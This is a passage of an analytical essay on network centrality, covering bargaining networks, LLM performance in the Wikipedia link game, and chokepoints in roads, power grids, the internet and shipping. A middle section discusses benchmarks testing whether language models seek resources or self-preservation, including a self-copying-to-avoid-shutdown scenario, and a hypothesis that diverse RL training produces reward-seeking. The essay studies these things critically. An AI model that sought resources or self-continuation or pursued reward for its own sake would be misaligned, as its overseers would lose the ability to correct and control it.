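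In the line of five, positions 2 and 3 each have two one-step walks, and both have six three-step walks. But position 3 has four two-step walks and position 2 has three, and position 3 also has more walks of every other even length. The middle is therefore ahead for every positive β and behind for every negative one within the allowed range. The documentation page igraph's *Find Bonacich Power Centrality Scores of Network Positions* gives these scores:

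| β | Middle | Positions 2 and 4 | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| −0.2 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 1.58 | 0.00 |

The scores can change a lot with β, especially when it is negative. The igraph page therefore warns users not to choose it arbitrarily. A researcher who already knows who won can easily find a value of β that gives the right order, so such a match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

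In another of Cook's networks, no value of β gives the right ranking. One of its seven people is in the middle, linked to three others, each of whom is also linked to one person at the edge. By the same reasoning as for the line, if the group completes as many 24-point exchanges as it can, the three intermediate people always trade and the other four compete to trade with them. The intermediate people did do better than the others in Cook and colleagues' simulation. But Bonacich's measure gives the same ranking as degree for every β, with the middle person first, because each person's number of two-step walks is exactly twice their number of links, and the counts of longer walks are also proportional to the number of links. To fix this, Bonacich counted the links from the edge towards the intermediate people but not the links back, which he acknowledged was an ad hoc solution.

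A later definition of power avoids the parameter β. It sets each person's power equal to the sum of the reciprocals of their neighbours' power:

$$x_i=\sum_j\frac{a_{ij}}{x_j}$$

The weaker a neighbour is, meaning the smaller its $x_j$, the more it adds to the sum. The equations have no exact solution for the line of five, because the power of position 1 would have to be $1/x_2$, and the power of position 2 would then be $x_2+1/x_3$, which is larger than $x_2$. Adding a small term $0.15/x_i$ for each person, as if everyone could also trade a little with themselves, makes the equations solvable. Positions 2 and 4 then score about 2.87, the middle 0.87 and the ends 0.60. With the same addition, the intermediate people also come first in the seven-person network, with 2.27, compared with 1.43 for the middle and 0.67 for the edge. This definition therefore predicts the winners in both networks,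 but it relies on a different arbitrary constant.

### Why rivals matter

Suppose the person in position 5, with whom position 3 could never make a 24-point exchange, leaves the line. Position 3 is now on the shortest paths of only two pairs instead of four, but its bargaining position becomes strong. Position 4 has lost its other partner and depends on position 3, and all four remaining people can trade in the same round. With β at −0.5, Bonacich's score for position 3 rises from zero to the same level as position 2's.

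This is why a centrality measure that works for a lone traveller may fail when other agents are present. A lone traveller who passes through a bottleneck can use it again on the next trip, so betweenness is a reasonable measure of its usefulness. In the gem puzzles, players use up their own options, and well-connected surroundings become more valuable. In the bargaining game, other people use up a player's options, and a position is strong if its neighbours have few alternatives. Similarly, in the two-agent POWER simulations, the value of a cell near a corridor depended on whether the other agent was inside the corridor.

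The bargaining experiments assigned people to positions and measured how much they earned there. Someone who understood the game would presumably choose position 2 or 4, but the experiments did not test this. The subgoal experiments let people choose, but included no rivals who could occupy or close a bottleneck. A combined experiment could let several couriers compete for a single bus stop and measure how much each would pay to control it.

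## Tests of language-model agents

Unlike the people in these experiments, who had to learn small, unfamiliar networks, language models already encode a good deal about one very large network, Wikipedia. Several groups have tested them on it with the Wikipedia link game, in which the player starts at one article and has to reach another by clicking only on links within the articles. Each article is a state, each link is an action and each game sets a new goal. An article that players pass through on the way to many different targets is therefore a waypoint.

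### Heading for hub pages

In *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (2012), West and Leskovec analysed more than 30,000 games that people played on a small version of Wikipedia with about 4,000 articles. Most players went through a hub, an article with many links, early in the game. After that, they chose articles by how closely their subject matched the target's. One player, for example, got from "Dik-dik", a small antelope, to "Albert Einstein" by way of the hub "Water", then "Electron" and "Quantum mechanics".

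The median finished game took four clicks, not counting clicks that players took back, while the shortest route usually took three. The four-click median overstates how well people played, because it excludes the 54% of games they abandoned. When West and Leskovec corrected for abandoned games and counted every click, the median rose to six.

An agent that knew all the links would take a shortest path. The players knew their goal but not the map, which gives a different reason to value hubs. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people use Wikipedia, explains that hubs maximise the chance of finding a page closer to the target. If each link has a 2% chance of leading closer, the chance that at least one helps is 32% for the median article in West and Leskovec's network, which has 19 links, and over 99% for the largest hub, which has 294. A hub is therefore a useful intermediate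 stop for an agent that is uncertain about the route rather than the goal. Reaching one doesn't guarantee success. According to the review, people who give up also tend to move quickly to hubs, but then drift away from the target's subject.

Language models describe the same strategy. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) used a graph of 549,232 articles and gave each model 30 steps to reach its target. At every step, the model saw the target, the pages it had visited and the titles of up to 50 links. The table shows the percentage of games each model won and, in brackets, the average number of steps it took beyond the shortest route.

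| Model | Shortest route 3–4 steps | 5–6 steps | 7–8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 (1.5) | 69.8 (3.0) | 29.0 (5.8) |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 (1.8) | 60.0 (2.7) | 15.0 (6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 (1.7) | 56.7 (3.4) | 16.0 (10.1) |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5 (2.5) | 39.3 (4.2) | 7.0 (5.1) |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5 (7.3) | 9.3 (7.8) | 0 |

These results date from February 2026, and newer models may do much better.

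Ziomek and colleagues also read the reasoning of two models in 18 games each. Gemini 3 explicitly described heading for hubs as a strategy in 72% of its games, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 94%. In one game, Gemini had to get from an article on a French village to one on fibrin, a protein involved in blood clotting. It chose "France", reasoning that such a broad article would probably lead to medicine and then to blood.

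This evidence covers what the models wrote in a few games, not how many links the pages they visited had. The set-up also made hubs more useful than they are in the ordinary game. When an article had more than 50 links, the software showed only the 50 closest to the target, which helped models at hubs with hundreds of links but not at articles with 20. Ziomek and colleagues also tried a version that still always listed the best link but replaced the others with random ones. Most models did about as well as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53% to 33% on the middle level.

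Models also got stuck. Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited in 66% of the inspected games, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 61%. In one game, Gemini was looking for a village in northern India and spent most of its last 23 steps going back and forth between the pages for two nearby places, "Bawal" and "Rewari". A simple count of visits would make these pages look like important waypoints, but the model visited them often because it was failing.

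Comparisons with people give mixed results. Margiotta, Croce and Basili found in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia Graph Navigation* that GPT-4.1 won all 120 games when it could see the available links, while people's success rates ranged from about 56% in the easiest group to 0% in the hardest. Ziomek and colleagues found that, in a set of easy public games, people took on average at least one more unnecessary step than the models.

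Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026), in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, found by contrast that GPT-4o took less efficient routes than people. They used almost seven million English articles and allowed 100 steps. GPT-4o won 71% of its games, comparable to the success rate of nine human players, but its successful routes averaged about 22 steps more than the shortest possible.

Hickey and colleagues also compared how the numbers of extra steps were distributed. If a route has $n$ difficult steps and each attempt at one succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of wasting exactly $x$ steps is

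$$\binom{x+n-1}{x}(1-p)^x p^n$$

The best fit was $n$ close to 1 for the models, as if a single difficult step accounted for all the delay, and about 3 for people, which is consistent with advancing in stages. The prompt might partly explain the difference, because it did not tell the models which pages they had already visited. They would have found it hard to carry a plan from one step to the next, whereas the models in Ziomek and colleagues' test could see their route so far.

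### Which centrality measure fits the visits

Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026), in *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*, compared several centrality measures with the number of times people visited each article. They used 70,770 games from the website that West and Leskovec used, and simulated random walkers that started at the same articles and took the same number of steps. One measure was PageRank, the share of time a random walker spends on a page in the long run. This share is proportional to degree in a network with two-way links, but Wikipedia's links run one way. The table shows the correlations.

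| Measure | People | Random walker | Walker that favours pages with many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Degree | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Betweenness | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Closeness | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

PageRank correlates best with people's visits, but this is weak evidence that people find high-PageRank pages useful. The visits of walkers with no goal correlate more strongly with every measure than people's visits do. The correlations probably reflect how easy some pages are to reach. For example, 1,551 articles in this network link to "United States". Bertics and colleagues did not simulate walkers that take shortest paths, so the figures can't show how closely people's visits match those of an optimal traveller.

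A better test of convergence is whether people with different targets make the same choices more often than the links alone would predict. The games covered about 40,000 pairs of start and target, with a median of one game per pair, so most players leaving the same article had different targets. Bertics and colleagues took groups of 15 routes out of the same article and recorded how they split up. On average, people's routes split into 5.5 branches at a time, compared with 7.0 for random walkers. An article's degree (its number of links) explained 51% to 71% of the variation in branching for the different kinds of walker, but only 24% to 36% for people. People with different targets therefore converge in this game, and degree accounts for only part of that convergence.

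Centrality also makes a poor rule for choosing the next page. Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues (2025), in *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace*, tested an agent that always moved to the unvisited neighbour with the highest betweenness. It reached 2 of 10 targets within 5,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random reached 9. An agent that used a small language model to pick the title most similar to the target reached all 10. All the games began at the same article, so the exact rates mean little. The betweenness agent probably failed because betweenness counts routes to every target, while an agent is looking for only one, so the score gives it no reason to leave a hub for an obscure page. Centrality can still predict which pages a population of agents will pass through, even if it doesn't describe how any of them chooses.

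Bertics and colleagues did not test language models, so their ranking of the measures applies only to people. Ziomek and colleagues describe models seeking hubs, which suggests that degree would fit models well too. But hubs in Wikipedia also tend to have high betweenness, so we can't determine from the models' remarks about hubs which measure would fit best.

### Empowerment without a map

Most tasks for language-model agents don't come with a graph. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to estimate an agent's influence from text records of what it did and what happened next. The agent's policy depends on the model and its prompt, which may include memories and earlier reasoning. The paper's main measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what follows, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The same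 calculation can be done for one state, or for one action in a state, which could help identify when an agent's choice matters most.

Like Yang and colleagues' measure for the bystander, this is the influence an agent actually has, not the most it could have. For a single step from state $s$,

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid s,A)$$

where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the next state and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If every action has a certain result and different actions lead to different states, the last term is zero and the measure equals the entropy of the agent's choice.

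Suppose an optimal traveller in the kite has to go to one of the other nine states, each equally likely. If it breaks ties at random, its effective empowerment over one step is 2.44 bits at D, 1.54 at H and 0 at J, where it can only move to I. Degree ranks these three states in the same order. But if the traveller at D always wants to go to F, its effective empowerment there falls to zero, although it has as many options as before and gets what it wants. An analyst therefore has to observe the agent pursuing varied goals to learn how useful a state is, because records of one agent doing one job mainly show how variable its behaviour is.

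The paper argues that higher empowerment means higher expected reward when rewards are uniformly distributed. POWER usually relies on the same kind of assumption about goals, which has the same weakness here. A model that steers firmly towards the wrong page has a lot of influence over where it ends up but still loses the game.

### Instrumental goals in written scenarios

Players can use Wikipedia pages as waypoints, but no page gives them money or access, and nobody can take a page away. Researchers have mostly used written scenarios instead to test whether models pursue resources or self-preservation.

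InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, contains 76 tasks in six groups based on the classic list of convergent drives. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies it to successive versions of the language model OLMo-3, saved during training. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparing versions of one model is a good way to study the effect of training, because different models vary in many other ways. A second language model scores each response between 0 and 1. The instrumental rate is the share of responses whose scores pass a threshold of 0.5.

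With only 76 tasks, this rate is imprecise. If the true rate were 20%, the margin of error would be about ±9 percentage points, even if the tasks were a random sample of relevant situations. The six groups average about 13 tasks each, so differences between them are even less reliable.

The paper also measures how often two judges agree on whether a response passes the threshold. High agreement is reassuring only if instrumental responses are fairly common, because two judges that each flagged 5% of responses at random would agree about 90% of the time.

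The larger problem is that a prompted scenario cannot establish a standing tendency. Suppose a prompt describes an agent that is about to be shut down and has a chance to copy itself. The model's answer shows how it responds when someone presents that opportunity, but not whether it would look for one during ordinary work, give up reward to get it or keep trying after a setback. In terms of a state graph, the prompt puts the agent one step from the target and tests a single move, while convergence is about whether agents go there from many starting points.

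Changing a prompt's wording can change the agent's goal. "Complete the project" and "complete the project at any cost" imply different reward functions, so a higher rate under the second wording is not alone evidence of convergence. To test for convergence, an experimenter would keep the situation fixed and vary only the goal. If the model sought the same resource whether it had to write a report, run a shop or play chess, the resource would look like a convergent target. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* treats convergence as conditional in this way, and cites arguments, like Gallow's, that agents with different goals may choose different intermediate steps.

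None of these studies correlates an AI agent's resource-seeking with centrality in a state graph. InstrumentalEval includes resources but no graph, and the Wikipedia experiments have only a graph. A direct test would need an environment with both, such as a simulated computer network where an agent can acquire and lose passwords.

### Convergence through training

Training could make different tasks favour the same behaviour even when they share no states. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what will earn a high score and does that, whatever the task.

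The post starts from the idea that patterns of reasoning that correlate with high reward become more common during training. In its toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. The boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against diversity, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor.

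A simpler calculation shows why diversity could matter. Suppose each of 1,000 training episodes multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in it by 1.01. A general strategy works in every environment but starts with a hundredth of the weight of each local trick, which works in only one.

| Environments | Episodes in each | Final weight of the general strategy relative to each trick |
|---|---|---|
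| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 77 |

The general strategy gains from all 1,000 episodes in every row, but each trick gains only from the episodes in its own environment.

This resembles convergence in a state graph, with environments in place of goals and strategies in place of waypoints. A strategy spreads if it earns reward in many environments, much as a state has high source-specific betweenness if it lies on the way to many goals. But a coding task and a game of chess may have no states in common, so there is no single graph in which to calculate a strategy's centrality. Another difference is that agents in a state graph share a means to different final goals, whereas if training produces a system that seeks reward for its own sake, the convergence is on a final goal.

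In the calculation, the general strategy works as well as each trick. But if the tricks work better once the system has learned them, more training in each environment could favour them instead. Similarly, Li and McClelland's small transformers partly lost their early preference for central nodes as they learned individual routes.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. A strategy the model never tries earns no reward, so training will not reinforce it even if it would work in every environment. A state's betweenness, however, does not depend on whether any agent has found that state.

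## Centrality and critical points in real infrastructure

Engineers and geographers have tested centrality scores on networks far larger than the ones people learned in the laboratory. They compute the scores on a map of roads, power lines or internet links, then compare them with what the system carries or with the estimated losses from a failure. The nodes in these maps are junctions, substations or companies rather than states of the world, so the maps are not state graphs. But the comparisons show how well scores computed from links can predict real flows where those flows have been measured.

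Borgatti's point that each centrality measure assumes a kind of traffic matters a great deal for real infrastructure. *Multiple abrupt phase transitions in urban transport congestion* (2020) lists three assumptions behind betweenness: a rule for choosing routes, the number of trips from each origin to each destination, and a description of how traffic behaves on the way. Standard betweenness assumes, for instance, that there are no queues.

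A chokepoint is a component whose loss or control affects a large share of what flows through the system. A busy component is not necessarily a chokepoint, because its traffic may be able to take another route. A centrality score can therefore predict how much traffic a component carries without predicting how much damage its loss would cause.

### Where road trips begin and end

In *Intra-City Urban Network and Traffic Flow Analysis from GPS Mobility Trace*, Leung, Chan and colleagues (2011) used GPS records from more than 500 taxis in San Francisco and more than 4,000 in Shanghai. They kept only trips with passengers, since empty taxis tend to wait where fares are likely. They then counted the trips through each of roughly 10,000 junctions in San Francisco and 13,000 in Shanghai.

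They compared these counts with degree, closeness and several versions of betweenness, which measured the length of a route by the number of road segments, by distance or by estimated travel time. A further version gave some trips more weight than others. In general, the weighted betweenness of junction $k$ is

$$C_B^{f}(k)=\sum_{s\neq t}f(s,t)\,\frac{g_{st}(k)}{g_{st}}$$

where $f(s,t)$ is the amount of traffic from $s$ to $t$, and setting it to 1 for every pair gives back the ordinary measure. Leung and colleagues had no complete record of trips, so they used restaurants as a proxy for places people travel to and from. Each junction got a weight based on the restaurants within 150 metres, and $f(s,t)$ was the product of the two junctions' weights.

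The table gives the correlations with taxi traffic. The smoothed figures come from comparing the two maps after blurring both slightly, to reduce the effect of GPS readings matched to the wrong one of two parallel roads.

| Measure | San Francisco | San Francisco, smoothed | Shanghai | Shanghai, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Closeness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
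| Betweenness, fewest segments | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Betweenness, shortest distance | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Betweenness, fastest route | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Fastest route, weighted by restaurants | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Restaurants alone | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

On the smoothed map of San Francisco, the restaurant weights raise the share of variation that centrality explains (the squared correlation) from 15% to 61%. Restaurants alone also do better there than any unweighted centrality score, so knowing where people wanted to go was more useful than knowing the shape of the street network. In Shanghai, the weights raise the share only from 66% to 69%.

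Even that small gain depends on the method of reconstructing the taxis' routes. The taxis reported their positions about once a minute, often several junctions apart, and the table uses an online routing service to fill the gaps. When Leung and colleagues left the gaps unfilled, the restaurant weights lowered the smoothed correlation in Shanghai from 0.68 to 0.63. Filling gaps with fast routes also favours any score that assumes drivers take fast routes.

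Mobile phone data measure trips better than restaurant data do. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *A spatial interaction incorporated betweenness centrality measure*, used phone locations to estimate the traffic between 1,458 intersections in Shenzhen, a long, narrow city with several centres. The streets with the highest ordinary betweenness are mostly in the middle of the city, because many shortest paths between the north-east and the west cross it. Weighting by trips moves the highest scores to the southern districts, where most of the business and people are. Where trip data are unavailable, Wu and colleagues suggest a gravity model, in which traffic between two places grows with the number of trips each generates and falls with distance.

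Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring freeway traffic volume with spatial interaction enhanced betweenness centrality*, tried something similar on motorways around Beijing. They counted hourly traffic at 2,080 toll stations on one day and trained machine-learning models to predict it. The models used the hour and either ordinary betweenness or versions weighted by statistics about the cities at either end, such as GDP and population density. The weighted versions raised R², the share of variation explained, by 14% on average.

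About half of that average comes from one of the fifteen comparisons, in which R² for large passenger vehicles rose from 0.29 to 0.61. Without it, the average gain is about 7%. The unweighted models already had an R² above 0.8 for every other type of vehicle, but we can't attribute all of this to betweenness, because the models also used the time of day as an input.

Findings about unweighted betweenness vary from city to city. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Urban Traffic-Flow Characteristics*, found that it predicted taxi traffic poorly in Qingdao. *A novel approach to model traffic on road segments* reports that earlier centrality studies, most of which measured routes by their turns, explained over 60% of the variation in vehicle traffic but less of that in pedestrian traffic. According to *Slower but Faster* (2026), betweenness correlates only moderately with observed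 flows, but is proportional to the load on each node in traffic models that send everyone along shortest paths. It fits those models so well because it also assumes that traffic takes shortest paths.

*Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* (Velikonivtsev, Alimaskina and colleagues, 2025) maps two large cities, the bigger with almost 100,000 road segments. The roads with the highest PageRank were in dense street networks within districts, while those with the highest betweenness were often high-capacity arteries linking different parts of the city. These arteries can carry more vehicles without slowing down, so a score that predicted traffic volume well might still predict congestion poorly.

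A high score also seems more informative than a low one. *Where to look for power Laws in urban road networks?* compared flow with betweenness in two cities and found that quiet junctions always had low betweenness, while busy junctions could have high or low betweenness. A list of the most central junctions would therefore contain mostly busy ones but miss other busy junctions. The paper also reports that removing the most central junctions does not always reduce a road network's connectivity much, because cities have many parallel streets.

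### Why current ignores the shortest path

A driver picks one route, but electric current divides among all the routes available. In a common approximation for high-voltage grids, the power flowing from node $i$ to node $j$ is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{X_{ij}}$$

where θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each node and $X_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, which is roughly how much it impedes alternating current. The power entering a node, including any generated there, must equal the power leaving it. These conditions determine every flow in the grid, and nothing in them refers to a shortest path.

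Suppose a power station sends 90 megawatts to a city by two routes. One is a direct line, and the other passes through a substation on two lines, each identical to the direct one. The second route has twice the reactance, so it carries half as much power, 30 megawatts compared with 60 on the direct line. The substation has a betweenness of zero because the shortest path avoids it.

Now suppose each line can carry at most 70 megawatts. If the substation fails, all 90 megawatts shift to the direct line, which overloads and disconnects, and the city loses power. If each line could carry 100 megawatts, the same failure would do no harm. The substation's betweenness is zero in both cases. Newman's random-walk version of betweenness describes the flow better, because it gives the substation a third of the traffic when the lines are identical, but it doesn't include capacity either.

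Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They simulated the loss of up to ten nodes from a standard test network and from each of 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, which had 336 to 1,473 nodes each. They removed nodes at random or in order of degree, betweenness, or power carried (most or least first).

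They measured the damage by the increase in average path length, by connectivity loss (the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach), and by the size of the blackout in a model of cascading failure. The model recalculates the flows after each failure and disconnects lines that stay overloaded.

The worst order of removal was different for each of the three measures. Removing nodes in order of betweenness lengthened paths the most, removing them by degree caused the greatest loss of connectivity, and removing them by power carried caused the largest blackouts. Losing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least.

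Across all the simulations, connectivity loss and blackout size had a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was 0.62 when nodes failed in order of degree and only 0.14 when they failed in order of betweenness. Many failures that left over 90% of connections to generators intact still led to very large blackouts. This is consistent with the example of the city, since a grid can stay connected while the remaining lines have too little capacity.

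Betweenness was still somewhat useful as a rough guide, since removing high-betweenness nodes caused larger blackouts on average than removing random ones. Hines and colleagues conclude that protecting substations with high betweenness, degree or power flow is probably cost-effective. However, their evidence comes from a model that simplifies the behaviour of operators and protective equipment, not from historical blackouts.

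*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) found a similar pattern in data on cascading failures for three standard test grids and a model of the British network. In the test grids, a randomly chosen line that takes part in cascades has higher betweenness than a randomly chosen line that does not 62% to 71% of the time. In the British network the figure is 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance, probably because power there has many alternative routes.

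Betweenness was much worse at predicting how severe a cascade would be. The rank correlation between the betweenness of the first line to fail and the unmet demand for electricity ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. Betweenness did predict how easily a grid would fragment. In a test grid of 118 nodes, removing 35% of the lines in order of betweenness left 36% of the nodes in the largest connected piece, while removing the same number at random left 69%. Fragmentation depends only on links, so we should expect betweenness to predict it.

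### Seeing the internet from a few places

Nobody can see all the routes that internet traffic follows. The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, which are networks each run by one organisation, such as an internet provider. These networks tell their neighbours which routes they use, and researchers collect the announcements from the small number of networks that share them. In *The (thin) Bridges of AS Connectivity*, Fontugne, Shah and Aben (2017) used 326 such viewpoints, which covered about 16 million of an estimated 2.5 billion routes, or 0.6%.

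The small share matters more because it isn't a random sample. Every observed route ends at a viewpoint, so networks near the viewpoints look more central than they are. For example, if we could observe only the trips in the kite that end at J, node I would seem a more important waypoint than node H, although H has the higher betweenness overall. Betweenness computed from sampled routes is source-specific betweenness averaged over an unrepresentative set of places.

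In an artificial example with 13 networks and three viewpoints, Fontugne and colleagues found that a small network at the edge scored 0.38 because it hosted a viewpoint; with complete data, it would have scored 0.15. A regional provider that carried other networks' traffic scored 0.16 instead of 0.42.

Their solution is a measure called AS hegemony. For each viewpoint, they calculate the share of its routes that pass through network $k$. They sort these shares from lowest to highest, discard the extremes at both ends and average the rest:

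$$H(k)=\frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{j=m+1}^{n-m}B_{(j)}(k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of viewpoints, $B_{(j)}(k)$ is the $j$-th lowest share, and $m$ is the number discarded at each end, which is a tenth of the viewpoints in the main analysis. An unusually large share of the routes seen from a viewpoint inside or next to network $k$ pass through $k$, so that share is likely to be discarded. In the artificial example, the small network's score falls to 0.08 and the regional provider's becomes 0.25. Both scores are lower than the true values but in the right order. On real data, about 20 well-spread viewpoints gave nearly the same scores as all 326.

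Fontugne and colleagues also gave more weight to routes that led to more internet addresses, at least for IPv4, the older and more widely used addressing system. This weighting serves the same purpose as the restaurants in San Francisco, because a route to a large network probably matters to more people than a route to a tiny one.

From 2004 to 2017, hegemony scores fell for most networks as they built more direct connections with each other. But the scores of the eight most dominant networks held steady or rose. By 2017, the largest international carriers scored above 0.05, while most other networks scored below 0.03. Dependence was much more concentrated in the newer IPv6 system, where one carrier had a score of 0.46.

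The same method can show which networks a destination depends on, using only the routes that lead there. If a network has a single provider, that provider scores 1. Google depended on a few large carriers until about 2012, but by 2017 no other network scored above 0.01 on the routes to it, because Google had connected directly to others in so many places. A large company can greatly reduce its dependence on a central carrier within a few years, while that carrier remains central for everyone else.

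Hegemony describes the routes in use, so it doesn't measure how well traffic would recover if a network failed. A company with two providers that sends all its traffic through one may look wholly dependent on that provider, even though it could switch to the other.

Hegemony also measures who carries traffic to a service, not who relies on it. Google needs hardly any other network, but a business that keeps all its data with Google depends on it completely. The calculation leaves out this dependence because every destination scores 1 on the routes to itself. Measuring dependence on cloud companies would require a different map, with services as nodes and links showing which services need which others to run. *Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (2021) describes a related problem with the betweenness of links. A link to a network with no other connections gets a fairly high score, since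 every route to that network uses it. In the kite, the link from I to J ranks fourth of 18, although breaking it would disconnect only J.

### Straits, detours and substitutes

Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, report that ship transits through the Strait of Hormuz fell by 96% between February and March 2026, to fewer than three a day. They argue that the value of the trade passing through a strait does not measure the damage from closing it, which can be greater. A refinery that receives no crude oil produces no fuel, so its customers go short too, but a buyer that can find another supplier may lose very little.

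The model covers twelve maritime chokepoints and the trade in inputs among 50 industries in each of 87 economies. When a passage closes, some ships take a longer route and lose part of the cargo's value to the detour. Buyers and sellers who are cut off from each other then look for new partners, but they can't replace all of the lost trade. Finally, the model calculates how much production falls when industries receive fewer inputs, and in the wrong proportions.

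Closing Hormuz alone removes production worth about 2.8% of world GDP in this model. Including the pipelines that bypass the strait lowers the estimate by at most half. About four fifths of the loss begins with producers that run short of inputs. South Korea loses production worth about 10% of its GDP because it gets most of its crude oil and gas from the Gulf, and the exporters behind the strait lose even larger shares. At all twelve chokepoints, economies that mainly sell through the passage lose a larger share of GDP than those that mainly buy through it. The sellers often export one or two commodities along a single route, while buyers usually have more suppliers.

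The model assumes a long, determined closure and ignores stockpiles and the substitution higher prices would encourage, so these figures are not forecasts. It also leaves out goods bound for households, which makes the losses too low in that respect. Veetil and Vemmarath say that even the closure of 2026 cannot test the model's loss estimates, although it helps them set some of its parameters.

The importance of a sea passage depends as much on whether ships have a detour as on how many ships use it. A strait that is the only exit from an enclosed sea is like the single doorway between two rooms, while a canal that saves a voyage around a continent is like Şimşek and Barto's shortcut. In 2021 a ship blocked the Suez Canal, which carries about an eighth of world seaborne trade, but other ships could still go around Africa.

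A passage's importance also depends on where it lies relative to other chokepoints. Suppose two passages lie on the same route, and one long detour avoids both but loses a fifth of each cargo's value. If both close, the ships take the detour once and 80% of the value survives. If each passage needed its own detour with the same proportional loss, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% would survive. Betweenness counts every ship in full at each passage, so adding the scores would exaggerate the effect of closing two passages that share a detour. In the model, the loss from closing three Middle Eastern passages together is about a tenth less than the sum of the losses from closing each separately. For groups of passages that mostly carry different cargo or have separate detours, the combined loss is within 3% of the sum.

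A map of sea routes does not capture every way that buyers depend on chip suppliers. Veetil and Vemmarath point out that Taiwanese semiconductors leave the island by air, so closing the nearby sea lanes does not stop those exports in their model. But a buyer might depend on a particular factory for a chip that nobody else makes. The model would probably understate this dependence, because it treats all suppliers in the same broad industry as possible substitutes. Studying it would require a map of individual products and the factories able to make them.

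Time is missing from all the centrality scores. As a first approximation, the trade lost when a passage closes is

$$\text{loss}\approx\text{daily flow}\times\text{share with no substitute}\times\text{days until repair}$$

Suppose a busy passage carries 100 units a day, a tenth of which have no other route, and it closes for six days. The loss is 60 units. If a quiet passage carries 20 units a day, none of which have another route, and it closes for 60 days, the loss is 1,200 units. The quiet passage would have a lower flow score, but its closure causes twenty times the loss. The Suez blockage lasted six days because salvage crews could free the ship, while a war or a drought can restrict a passage for much longer.

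The formula leaves out delay, which can be harmful even if everything eventually arrives. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) found that losing roads between African cities can force long detours even where the network stays connected. In North Africa alone, 1,092 roads had no substitute.

### Watching a hub or denying its use

Someone who controls a central component may have a reason to keep it working rather than let it fail or close. Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way states exploit hubs in the networks that carry money, information and goods. They distinguish a panopticon effect, in which a state watches what passes through a hub, from a chokepoint effect, in which it cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it.

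The right centrality measure depends on whether someone wants to watch a hub or close it. A watcher gains from all the traffic that goes through the hub, even if it could have gone another way, while closing the hub harms only those who have no good alternative. In the kite, a watcher at F sees 23% of the 36 trips between other states. Closing F would block none of them and would lengthen only six, by one step each, because G offers another route. A watcher at H sees 39% of the trips between other states, and closing H would block all the trips that watcher sees. Betweenness is therefore a reasonable measure of what a watcher can see at either place, but it greatly overstates how much anyone could disrupt by closing F.

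Control also depends on law and institutions, which a map of links does not show. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States and its allies could both watch others through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international transfers, and exclude them from it. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no comparable institutions for making them cut off other countries. Both networks ran through central hubs, so centrality alone would not have predicted this difference.

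Farrell and Newman argue that hubs tend to last because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected, and members lose out by leaving unless others leave too. The internet data partly support this. The dominant carriers kept their positions for more than a decade, although Google found a way around them. A state that closes a hub gives everyone who depends on it much more reason to bypass it, as Google did, than a state that only watches quietly.

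*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. As in Cook's experiments, a central position has little bargaining power when its neighbours can trade with someone else. A hub gives its owner leverage over users who can't replace it before they run out of money or supplies. Two users of the same hub may differ greatly in how long they can last without it.

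## Identifying the assets an AI agent might seek

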